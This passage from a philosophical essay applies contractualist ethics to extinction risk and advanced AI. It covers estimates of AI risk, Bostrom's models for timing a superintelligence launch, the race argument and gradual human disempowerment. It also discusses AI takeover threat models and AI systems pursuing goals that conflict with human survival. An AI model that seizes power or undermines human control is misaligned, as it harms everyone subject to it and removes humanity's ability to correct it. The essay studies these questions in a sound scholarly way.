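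Heikkinen thinks reducing the risk of extinction has both problems. The chance of success is small, and most of the beneficiaries would gain existence, which Heikkinen supposes is a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty. (Contractualists who exclude merely possible people wouldn't count this benefit at all.) Longtermists could restrict their view to cases where future people have claims as serious as those of people alive now, but Heikkinen doubts many real projects would qualify. Heikkinen thinks longtermists would do better to argue against restrictions on aggregation.

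Heikkinen follows Frick in allowing that enough unidentified lives can outweigh one identified life. To keep the verdict in Sarah's case in favour of the poor households, Heikkinen stipulates that the AI research has a higher expected value, but not an overwhelmingly higher one. Longtermists won't accept this assumption, because they think the margin usually is overwhelming. Someone who follows Frick may therefore end up agreeing with longtermists for reasons that have nothing to do with complaints.

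### Volcanoes and programmes of prevention

Refusing to add up small chances also seems to rule out some ordinary public spending. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, describes a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. An engineering project would protect them completely, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, but the same money could save a patient called Donald, who will otherwise die. Since the risk is shared, contractualists seem to have to save Donald on either measure. Curran finds this hard to accept, because governments surely ought to prepare for disasters.

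She suggests that contractualists could judge whole programmes of prevention instead of single projects. One project will probably save nobody, but a country that prepares for floods, earthquakes and eruptions in many places can be confident that some of its work will save lives. If each of 100 projects had an independent 1 per cent chance of averting a disaster, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and with 300 projects it would be about 95 per cent. The government could then justify the programme ex post to people like Donald by pointing to lives it expects the programme to save.

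This helps only the ex post contractualist, because each resident still gains very little from the programme if the projects protect different cities. Curran raises two more problems. First, a 70 per cent chance of saving lives seems a good enough reason to fund a programme, but complaints discounted by 30 per cent are weaker than a dying patient's, so the contractualist would need partial aggregation to count them together. Second, a useless project could be justified by including it in a successful programme, provided it took nothing important from anyone else.

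Her second answer is that a small chance of success can have different causes. Engineers know how to build houses that stand up to earthquakes, so the main uncertainty is whether an earthquake will come. Over a long enough period one probably will, so the houses will probably save somebody. Curran thinks that with the far future, we are mostly uncertain whether anything we do will have the effect we want, and waiting longer doesn't reduce that uncertainty. She therefore expects contractualists to prefer projects that are likely to work, such as leaving money in trust. Bringing progress forward might also be fairly reliable, but five years' progress would probably make only a slight difference to each person's life.

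For the same reason, she thinks that how much a project reduces a risk matters, not how large the risk was to begin with. She allows one exception, which is that we might give extra weight to the complaints of people who face a very large risk, because they are badly off in expectation.

The initial risk also limits what a programme can achieve, which she doesn't discuss. In Arthur's case the whole risk is one in a million, so two gifts like his would remove it, and no programme could do more for each citizen. Suppose instead that the risk is 5 per cent and that 100,000 donors each face Arthur's choice. If their gifts to research add up, together they could remove the risk. If they treat patients instead, they will save a million people.

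Without aggregation, the patients still win, because each of them stands to lose far more than a 5 per cent chance of survival. But nobody has to run a 5 per cent risk of death to save a stranger, so with partial aggregation the citizens' complaints are now relevant. Together they amount to five million deaths, against a million patients. The verdict changes even though no single gift does more than Arthur's did. This matters to a contractualist because she judges principles, and a principle for donors applies to every donor.

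The verdict could change, without any aggregation, if the country chose between research and hospitals before anyone knew who would fall ill. Each citizen would then face a 1 per cent chance of becoming one of the patients and a 5 per cent chance of dying in the catastrophe, so everyone would have better prospects if the money went to research. But under Frick's decomposition test, the country would also have to justify each later refusal of treatment to a patient who was by then certain to die.

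### Malaria nets or the end of the world

Rethink Priorities compares funding the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides bednets in poor countries, with funding work to reduce the risk of extinction. It measures complaints ex ante, which it considers the most plausible approach.

The first step, drawn from Transmitter Room, is that contractualists should prevent a few grave harms rather than many tiny ones. The second extends this to probabilities. Suppose Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance, and you can remove either Amy's risk or all of theirs. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation and helping Amy would save half a life, but Amy's claim is fifty times as strong as anyone else's, so you should probably help her. The third step is that a donation to AMF raises somebody's chance of survival by more than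 a donation to extinction prevention raises anybody's.

For people now alive, the third step depends on the probabilities. The analysis cites Toby Ord's estimates of one in a million for an asteroid that ends humanity and one in thirty for the worst man-made danger other than AI. It adds that people in the field often assume their efforts might lower the risk of extinction by one in 10,000, which is a very small gain for each person.

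Rethink Priorities further discounts the claims of people not yet born. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so even two given parents are extremely unlikely to have any particular child. It infers from this that a particular future person has an extremely weak claim to our help.

This discount would excuse too much. In Parfit's example of the lazy technician, any particular person was just as unlikely to be conceived and end up living beside the leaking tank two centuries later. If that weakened their claims, the technician would owe them almost nothing. Rethink Priorities rejects the alternative of justifying ourselves to future people whoever they turn out to be, arguing that most people don't care about justifying themselves to the far future. But many people do feel answerable to whoever will live with their nuclear waste, and Scanlon's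 theory concerns what we could justify to others, whether or not we have them in mind. Curran reaches much the same conclusion without this discount. She assumes future people have the same kinds of complaint as anyone else, and finds those complaints weak only because we can do so little for each person.

Readers of the analysis objected that its reasoning doesn't favour malaria nets either. Suppose a net costs five dollars and lowers a child's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point. A million dollars would buy 200,000 nets and save about 200 children, though nobody could say which. If the same money would pay for an operation that one patient needs to survive, her claim is a thousand times as strong as any child's, and an ex ante contractualist should apparently pay for the operation. A defender could say that the analysis only compares options that donors already take seriously.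 This reply would preserve the ranking of nets above work on extinction, but it wouldn't make the conclusion that we should let the 200 children die easier to believe.

Risks of something much worse than death complicate the ranking. According to the analysis, a person facing a 0.02 per cent chance of fifty years of torture could have a stronger claim to have that risk halved than someone facing a 20 per cent chance of death has to have theirs halved. On the same analysis, it is doubtful that this favours work to prevent such outcomes in practice, partly because they are so improbable and partly because it would be strange to tell a child that you had let her catch malaria to very slightly reduce a remote risk of something worse.

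Rethink Priorities makes a larger concession about AI. If the chance that AI causes extinction is high enough, and a donor can reduce it by enough, preventing extinction clearly beats fighting poverty even for a contractualist. Rethink Priorities says the danger has to threaten people who are alive now, and doubts that most donors will think both the risk and their influence are large enough.

A larger future population wouldn't help a donor meet this condition. If Arthur's country had 100 trillion inhabitants, his gift would save 50 million lives in expectation, but each inhabitant would still gain only five chances in ten million. Under all four of the theories Curran considers, he should still treat the ten patients. If his gift instead cut each person's risk of death from 60 to 10 per cent, partial aggregation would favour the research even in a town of a thousand people. Hardly any donor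 could change anyone's chances that much, though a government or company that controlled most of the risk might.

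## The risk of death from advanced AI

The more likely a dangerous AI is to kill people, the more strongly they can object to the company that builds it. Published estimates of the risk range from less than one in ten thousand to one in four or more.

### What the estimates measure

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. When asked a similar question, people who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent.

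Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens our existence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that researchers were randomly given one of three versions of the question, each of which produced a median of 5 or 10 per cent. This suggests that small changes in wording made little difference, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, since all three versions were about extinction. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, and existential threat was not the main concern. Both results could be right, because a researcher can put the chance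 of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about other things.

A contractualist needs to know how likely AI is to kill any given person. The 2023 question doesn't measure this because it includes futures in which people survive without control. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closer. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people then alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. If everyone were equally likely to be a victim, a person who would otherwise live through the whole period would have at least a 0.2 per cent chance of being killed in the slow case and at least a 1 per cent chance in the rapid one.

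Other estimates are further apart. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. It lists the AI scientist Yann LeCun at below 0.01 per cent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. His figure covers what people, organisations and states might do with AI as well as failures of the AI itself.

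*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI might cause extinction. People might use it to produce something like a lethal pathogen, deliberately or by accident, or an AI might pursue its own goals that conflict with our survival. Experts disagree especially about the second. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, which may partly explain why their estimates differ so much.

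One of those ideas is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals will all try to gain it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this doesn't follow. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To be a danger on this scale, an AI would have to care so little about us that it was willing to disempower us permanently to gain power, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to show that AI systems are likely to be like this. He doesn't claim to have shown that the risk is negligible. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites experiments in which current systems misbehaved despite their developers' efforts, and puts the risk well into double-digit percentages.

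Contractualists can draw some conclusions about developers without settling this dispute. Anyone exposed to a possibly deadly technology has a generic reason to want its makers to show that it is safe enough before using it. Häggström also places the burden of proof on developers.

### Donors and developers

Suppose a donation would lower each person's chance of being killed by AI by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, it would save eight lives in expectation, but each person would have almost no complaint if the donor spent the money on something else. This is why Curran's philanthropist should treat his ten patients.

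Now suppose a company is about to launch a system that has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Each living person has a complaint against that risk of death, which is ten million times as large as the change in risk the donor could make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.05 to 0.08 per cent chance of dying each year. For one of them, the launch would impose at once about as much risk of death as fourteen years of ordinary life.

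Häggström compares the company to a taxi driver who offers to jump a canal bridge that has started to lift. The jump would save the passengers five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would say no. Pairwise comparison would forbid a launch just as easily if it offered only convenience for customers and profit for shareholders.

Another difference is that the donor fails to reduce a risk, while the company creates one. To separate this from the difference in size, imagine that a government could spend money to remove a 1 per cent risk of death from an asteroid, or could launch an AI that created a 1 per cent risk. Each action would change each person's risk of death by the same amount. But the money for the asteroid might otherwise save patients who are certain to die without it, and their claims would be stronger. The government can avoid creating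 the AI risk simply by not launching the AI, although this may deprive people of its benefits.

Curran directs her argument at reasons of beneficence, meaning reasons to help people. Someone could accept it completely, along with Rethink Priorities' conclusion that contractualist donors should usually prefer malaria nets, and still hold that developers may not create the danger. A government that could stop the company is in a third position, because it didn't create the risk but controls all of it. The main burden of stopping the launch may also fall on the company. Each citizen's complaint against the government is then nearly as strong as her complaint against the company.

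### When the benefits are large

Nobody could live by a principle that forbade every risk to humanity. Häggström points out that even crossing the street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development, because AI might save us from other dangers. He calls the highest such risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying this figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

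Häggström's argument isn't based on Scanlon's theory. To apply the theory, we can consider a principle that lets a firm impose a probability *p* of killing everyone for the sake of large benefits. Let *L* be what a particular person would lose by dying, and *B* what she would gain if the launch succeeded. The launch improves her prospects if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*

When *p* is 1 per cent, *B* must be more than about a hundredth of *L*. For somebody with fifty good years ahead, that is the equivalent of about six more good months, which isn't an enormous benefit. If everybody could expect to gain more than that, nobody would have an ex ante complaint against the launch. People who expect to gain nothing would still have their full complaint, and the contractualist would have to compare it with the complaints of those who would lose most from a ban.

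The acceptable level of risk depends greatly on whether AI's benefits are wealth or longer lives. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a utilitarian planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises the paper, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If the AI also lowers mortality, the planner will tolerate a much larger total risk. Binder's "A simple model of AGI deployment risk" (2021) similarly concludes that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who care about their own survival should accept even larger risks.

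### Bostrom's argument for existing people

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes dramatically. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, so his argument is especially relevant to contractualists who hold that merely possible people have no complaints.

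His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, rejuvenation could keep everybody's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent, but only because the gain in remaining life is so large. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the same reasoning would allow a risk of up to 33 per cent.

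People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the lower rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula implies that the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk falls by a tenth each year and *m*₀ is one in 40, this comes to about 19 per cent. A world that starts with a risk of 50 per cent should wait about nine years, and one that starts at 20 per cent about eight months. After that, the yearly chance of dying while waiting outweighs the improvement in safety.

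In Bostrom's models, people should wait longer if they care less about years in the distant future or if each extra year matters less to them, and should usually wait less if life after the launch would also be much better. He expects safety work to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he recommends moving quickly towards it and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. But he lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, and says his models don't by themselves support any policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic expected people to quote the calculation in favour of acceleration anyway. A reply defended it as one component of a more complex moral view.

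The models mostly treat humanity as a single patient with average prospects. Bostrom recognises that people's interests differ. By his formula, someone who expects only five more years of life, and would also be rejuvenated, should want to launch when the risk falls to about 65 per cent, while someone who expects 60 more years should wait until it falls to about 13 per cent. A contractualist can't settle their disagreement by averaging, because the risk that suits the first person would be forced on the second.

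The assumption that a life's value is proportional to its length is also doubtful. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. If most people have good reason to refuse that bet, a contractualist shouldn't assume that centuries of extra life compensate people for a large risk of losing the life they have.

### Haste for the sake of the sick

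Even under modest assumptions, pairwise comparison can favour releasing a powerful AI early. Suppose we can release it now or wait ten years until it is safe. Releasing it now adds five percentage points to everyone's risk of dying in that period, because it might kill everybody. But it would also provide better treatment for a serious disease, reducing a patient's risk of death from 60 to 35 per cent, including the extra five points.

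| Chance of dying within ten years | Delay | Haste | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sick person | 60% | 35% | 25 points lower |
| A healthy person | 2% | 7% | 5 points higher |

The sick person's complaint against delay is five times as strong as the healthy person's complaint against haste. Pairwise comparison therefore favors haste, and would do so even if there were one sick person and eight billion healthy ones. With a million patients, haste would save 250,000 of them in expectation and kill about 400 million other people.

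Switching to the ex post measure makes this worse. If the million patients' illnesses run their course independently, delay is practically certain to kill some patients who, unless the AI killed everyone, would have survived with the new treatment. The complaint of such a patient has nearly its full weight, while the complaint of a person killed by the AI has only a twentieth of its weight, because there is a 95 per cent chance that the AI will kill no one.

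Partial aggregation would reverse the verdict. Nobody has to accept a 5 per cent chance of death to improve a stranger's chances by 25 percentage points, so the healthy people's complaints are relevant, and eight billion of them easily outweigh those of a million patients. But a contractualist who refuses to aggregate needs a different objection to haste.

She might appeal to years of life. If the patient is 85 and the treatment would give her four more years, a 25-point improvement is worth about one year. A healthy 20-year-old with 60 years ahead would lose about three years from a five-point risk, so her complaint would be stronger. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, living much beyond about seventy adds little to how well a person's life has gone, which would further weaken the old patient's complaint. Bostrom rejects this view, which he thinks confuses age with the illness and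 loneliness that often come with it. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

The appeal to years fails for the simpler reason that some patients are children. A ten-year-old who would live another 60 years if she recovered gains about 15 years from haste, and under pairwise comparison one such child is enough to defeat the appeal.

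Fairness doesn't clearly count against haste either. It would be unfair if a company's owners took most of the profits while everyone shared the danger, but the company could answer that complaint by sharing the profits. The sick are also worse off than the healthy and less able to wait, so on Bostrom's account giving priority to the worst-off usually favours an earlier launch. The healthy have a better reply to the sick if there is another way to help them. Bostrom allows that specialised AI might produce medical breakthroughs without a full launch. If it could treat the disease nearly as well, the patient would lose little from delay and have only a weak complaint against it.

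Consent is a more serious matter. A heart patient decides for herself whether to risk an operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including billions of people who had never agreed to it.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to the age of a thousand. Generic reasons are not the same as actual preferences, but a preference that nearly everybody shares is some evidence of what those reasons are.

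Häggström accepts that giving each person a veto would forbid any project that affects many people, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A vote would answer the complaint that a private company is gambling with people's lives without giving them any say, but not the complaint of an outvoted 20-year-old who still faces the extra five percentage points of risk. Scanlon's test also doesn't require actual agreement, so the sick could argue that those who vote for delay are being unreasonable.

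The best reply is that developing advanced AI quickly endangers people who would otherwise be safe, while delaying it leaves sick people with diseases that nobody gave them. Suppose a doctor could raise a patient's chance of survival from 40 to 65 per cent only by using a vapour that would spread through the hospital and give everyone else there a 5 per cent chance of dying. Most people would think it wrong to use the vapour even if only one other person were in the building. The patient has more at stake than that person, but this doesn't entitle the doctor to risk someone else's life for her.

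A contractualist can explain this by considering how the doctor's principle would affect a person over her whole life. If others could impose a 5 per cent risk of death on her whenever someone else stood to gain 25 points, and did so twenty times, she would have about a 64 per cent chance of being killed. She would rarely be the patient who benefited. Defenders of haste could avoid this calculation by limiting their principle to superintelligence, which people might launch only once. But she would still have a reason to want some control over whether others endanger her life.

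This priority of not harming has limits, since we let ambulances speed although they occasionally kill pedestrians. To rule out the launch in the haste example, it would have to make a percentage point of imposed risk count for more than five times as much as a point of risk that the treatment removes. That weighting seems plausible when the imposed risk is a 5 per cent chance of death. It is less clear that the priority would rule out a launch that cured the same disease but added a hundredth of a point to everyone's risk.

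### "Others will build it anyway"

Developers sometimes say that stopping would achieve nothing because somebody else would build the same thing. Häggström thinks this helps explain why companies continue despite knowing the risks, but he warns that it doesn't automatically excuse them. He compares the argument to the reasoning of people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does what seems best for herself and everyone ends up worse off.

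Scanlon's test asks what would happen if people generally accepted the principle. Suppose a hundred developers each impose an independent 0.1 per cent risk of killing everyone, and each defends itself by pointing to the others. The total risk is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

As with the laboratories and their viruses, each living person bears the whole of this risk, and the benefits probably won't grow as fast as the risk. The excuse is also false here, since each developer that stops removes its own 0.1 per cent risk. If all hundred systems shared a single flaw, so that either all or none of them would kill everyone, the total risk would stay at 0.1 per cent and one developer's stopping would make no difference. But a principle that required all of them to stop would still remove the risk.

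A developer might reply that its rivals won't follow any such principle. Suppose the risk depends only on which company finishes first, and a careless rival would create a 5 per cent risk and a careful company 3 per cent. By finishing first, the careful company lowers everybody's risk by two percentage points. If the rival really can't be stopped, it is hard to see who could reasonably reject a principle that permits this. But the company has to be right about both its rival and itself. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. A principle that lets anyone join the race if they believe they will be safer than the others would have permitted all four companies to join.

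## Permanent loss of human control over the future

Human beings could be permanently disempowered and still be numerous and prosperous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way of getting it back, so a conquered country that might free itself in fifty years hasn't permanently lost its influence.

Humans could permanently lose control over the future without an AI seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could give up control a little at a time. Companies, governments and consumers would each have good reasons to replace people with machines in particular tasks, and nobody would have planned the result.

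### How people could lose control without a takeover

Institutions serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that economies and states need human workers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Customers can afford coffee mainly because they have jobs, as do the farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who supply it. If AI did almost all work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what those people wanted. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to competitors that used AI.

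States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him, and sometimes they refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to countries funded by oil, whose rulers can more easily ignore the public because they don't need its taxes. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as guards would hardly need its citizens.

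An ideology that ruins the people who believe in it tends to disappear along with them, which has limited how harmful ideologies can become. But if AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, an ideology could keep spreading however much it harmed them.

Using one institution to correct another could make people dependent on the second. If the government taxed the profits from AI and paid everyone an income, for example, people would rely on the government for money, but it would no longer need revenue from them. This is also why the change might be irreversible. A strike works only if somebody needs the strikers' labour, and an uprising has little chance against automated police that can detect it in advance. Any country that kept people in charge might also fall behind its rivals.

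### Whether everyone would lose it

Critics doubt that all humans would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online commentary, points out that people would still own capital after they stopped earning wages, and could tax AI systems' earnings. It also questions how the few dozen people running the leading states and companies, with truthful AI advisers, could fail to notice that they were losing power or to agree on a way to stop it. The commentary estimates that, if developers learn to make AI do what people want, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as a few people ending up with nearly all of it.

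*Also very rough response*, a comment in reply, argues that people could collectively lose control even if each AI system did what its developer wanted and approved of. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat working faithfully for it. The co-author isn't sure whether the diplomats would negotiate an end to the race or find cleverer ways of threatening one another.

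Jedlička (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026) objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control treat people as passive. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and many workers threatened by AI today are skilled professionals who may be better at organising. Europe, China and the United States also regulate AI very differently, so Jedlička thinks the future will probably differ between regions and doubts that a loss of control would be global and permanent.

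This makes a smooth loss of power less plausible, but people can resist most effectively while employers and governments still need them, so it matters a good deal whether they act early. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on AI and legal liability, offers the further reassurance that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. But Kulveit and colleagues already allow for elections, and worry that people might keep voting while the important decisions are made elsewhere.

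Which side is right matters a great deal to a contractualist. If a small group takes all the power, everyone else has a familiar complaint against its members, but it is much harder to say who has wronged whom when everybody loses power together.

### Who could object

People alive when control passes to AI lose power they already had, such as a worker's bargaining power or a citizen's influence through voting.

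But if the change is slow, each person who lives through it may lose little. Suppose human influence falls from 1 to 0 over five generations, by 0.2 in each. The people who lose the last 0.2 never had more than that. No one can complain of losing the whole amount, just as no one bears the whole of a risk that laboratories spread over a thousand years.

People born long after a loss of control raise a different difficulty. Suppose governments hand over control in 2050, and Ines is born in 2150. She is healthy and glad to be alive, and she would not have existed if they had kept control. On the types-of-persons approach, we would consider the standpoint of anyone living in 2150, who has a generic reason to want some say in how she is governed. If this reason is stronger than the reasons people in 2050 had for the handover, such as faster economic growth, then the handover wrongs Ines. Martin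 would reply that keeping control would have given other people a say instead, so Ines has no reason on her own behalf to prefer it.

Two complaints survive this criticism. First, if somebody could give control back during Ines's lifetime and won't, she has an ordinary complaint against them, because she will exist whatever they decide. This complaint applies when a group of owners keeps the power for itself, but not when the loss is permanent because nobody can undo it.

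Ines's other complaint, like those that Wallace defends, doesn't compare her life with a different history. She can object that she lives under a power accountable to no one, which is true whatever else might have happened. Telling her that she is happy seems a poor answer. A child born into slavery may owe her existence to the slave trade, and may even enjoy her life, but neither fact would justify keeping her as a slave. But the child's objection is mainly to the people who are enslaving her now. It is less clear what she could say to those who set up the system before she was born, since they couldn't have made *her* free.

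### A comfortable life in which nothing depends on us

Suppose the handover goes as well as possible. Everyone is healthy and rich, and the AI systems that run the world are kind. People can tell these systems what they would like, but the systems decide what the law is, what to build and where humanity will live, and nobody can overrule them.

Nobody can complain about her own well-being. If someone would have been ill or poor without the handover of control, her well-being even counts in favour of it.

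People have a strong complaint based on autonomy if the AI systems also run their private lives. Most of us want to choose our own work and spouse, even if someone else would choose better. Scanlon agrees that people have reason to value making their own choices, and not only because they usually know what will please them. But the systems could leave private life alone. Someone could then marry whom she liked, write novels and bring up her children, and lose only her part in deciding what happens to everyone.

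If eight billion people shared control over the future equally, each would have only one eight-billionth of it before the handover. Under the individualist restriction, no one can add other people's shares to her own when objecting to the handover. Each person therefore seems to lose so little that a slightly better health service would make up for it.

This reasoning must be mistaken, because it would also excuse a coup. A general who abolishes elections in a country of fifty million people takes from each citizen a vote that would almost certainly never have decided an election. Or suppose an official removes just one woman from the electoral register because of her religion. She loses just as little influence, yet she has a serious complaint, so the strength of her complaint can't come from how much influence she has lost.

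An official who denies one woman the vote treats her as less than her neighbours, who can still vote. In a world where people live comfortably but have permanently lost control over the future, nobody can make this complaint, because everyone has lost the same thing. If they have a complaint, it must be about their standing in relation to whatever governs them.

### Living at another's mercy

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers one account of such a complaint. He holds that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases and the other has no control over that interference. In his example, a rider lets a horse go wherever it likes. The horse still isn't free, because the rider could pull on the bridle at any moment.

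Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, discusses Robert Sparrow's argument applying this to AI. Sparrow thinks that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because nobody could overthrow it the way citizens can eventually overthrow a government that ignores them. People in the comfortable world would be in this position. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a paper on the economics of automation, notes that after a takeover AI could set human incomes at any level, including zero. In the comfortable world it sets them high, but people would stay rich only as long as it kept doing so.

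If Pettit is right, it doesn't matter that each person's share of control was tiny. Each person's complaint is that something has unchecked power over her, and she is subject to all of that power. She couldn't remove an elected government on her own either, but she can vote against it, sue it and campaign with others to remove it, on the same terms as anyone else.

Luck replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much. God, if God exists, could interfere in anyone's life, and no one could remove God from power. If we should want nothing to dominate us, it seems we should want God not to exist, however good God would be. Luck expects that many people who would welcome God's existence will therefore want to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

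A contractualist can partly answer this by asking whether some people may put others under such a being's power. She needn't decide whether its existence would be bad. A company that installed a ruler nobody could remove would have to justify this to everyone who had to live under it, whereas nobody installed God. Luck's comparison is still awkward for her, because God is perfectly good by definition, and if a company could somehow guarantee that its AI would be too, it would be harder to say what people had to fear. Some of the appeal of Pettit's view may come from the thought that no master's kindness is ever quite certain, and to that extent the complaint is about risk.

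Niko Kolodny's account in *The Pecking Order* (2023) depends less on what the powerful might do. He thinks much of what troubles us about domination is really inferiority, which means standing below another person in a hierarchy. This explains why a vote matters even though it almost never decides the outcome. A citizen has reason to want nobody else to have more say than she does, and that is possible however small her own say is.

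But for Kolodny, inferiority is a relation between persons. If the systems that run the comfortable world aren't persons, then being subject to them is more like being subject to the weather, and people are still one another's equals. So the complaint of inferiority may disappear if all human beings lose control together. It is strongest where a few people direct the AI, which *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers the more likely outcome.

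### How far this fits Scanlon's theory

Someone living under an unaccountable power can object that she isn't being respected, even if she is no worse off, just as the people kept off the lawn because of their race can. The people who make laws for a citizen now owe her a justification, even if they often fail to give one. After the handover, the decisions that shape her life would come from something that may be unable to owe her anything. If it is a machine that can't understand reasons, it can't wrong her, but she could still object that she was wronged by the people who put it in charge.

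This complaint satisfies both of Scanlon's restrictions, since it concerns the person's own status and doesn't rely on anyone else's loss. Ines can make it too, as long as we accept complaints that don't compare her life with an alternative. That is an advantage over complaints about influence or welfare. But the theory has no measure of the complaint's strength. Suppose a child is dying and only the handover could cure him. Pairwise comparison would require us to weigh his life against other people's standing in a world where they were otherwise doing well, and it is hard to believe that their standing would outweigh his life.

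The best reply is that curing him shouldn't require giving up control *permanently*. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it could be a grave mistake not to let well-behaved AI make decisions, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. But someone who lets a manager invest her savings isn't under his power if she can dismiss him. Similarly, people could let AI run hospitals, or even draft laws, while keeping the ability to take these jobs back. The child would lose little under a principle that allowed this and forbade only an irrevocable handover, so his objection to it would be weak. Kulveit and colleagues would point out that competition may put anyone who keeps control at a disadvantage. If so, the objection to the handover applies to governments that could have agreed on limits and didn't try.

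The agreement of everyone alive wouldn't settle the matter either. They could waive their own complaints, but Ines would have to live with the result without having been asked.

### Successors who are persons

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI systems are not persons. If they were persons who could understand and offer justifications, they and human beings would owe justifications to each other. The AI systems might also carry on the capacities that some people value in humanity.

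*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes robots that join the workforce as unionized legal persons and promise to give their earnings to charity. They soon do nearly all the work, and humans become a minority of the electorate with very little political power. If every voter counts equally, no human is inferior to any robot, and losing every election isn't the same as being dominated. A minority that always loses may still have a complaint if the majority ignores its interests. People could also object to how the majority came about, because a company that can copy a voter a million times can decide an election.

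The robots would owe their existence to the change, as Ines does, so they couldn't complain that their makers might have made other robots, or none. Once they exist, though, they can object to how others treat them. If humans stayed in charge by ensuring that no artificial person could ever challenge them, those persons could reject the arrangement, as Ines can, because they live under unaccountable power. Developers could avoid this objection by not creating such persons, because nobody would then exist to raise it.
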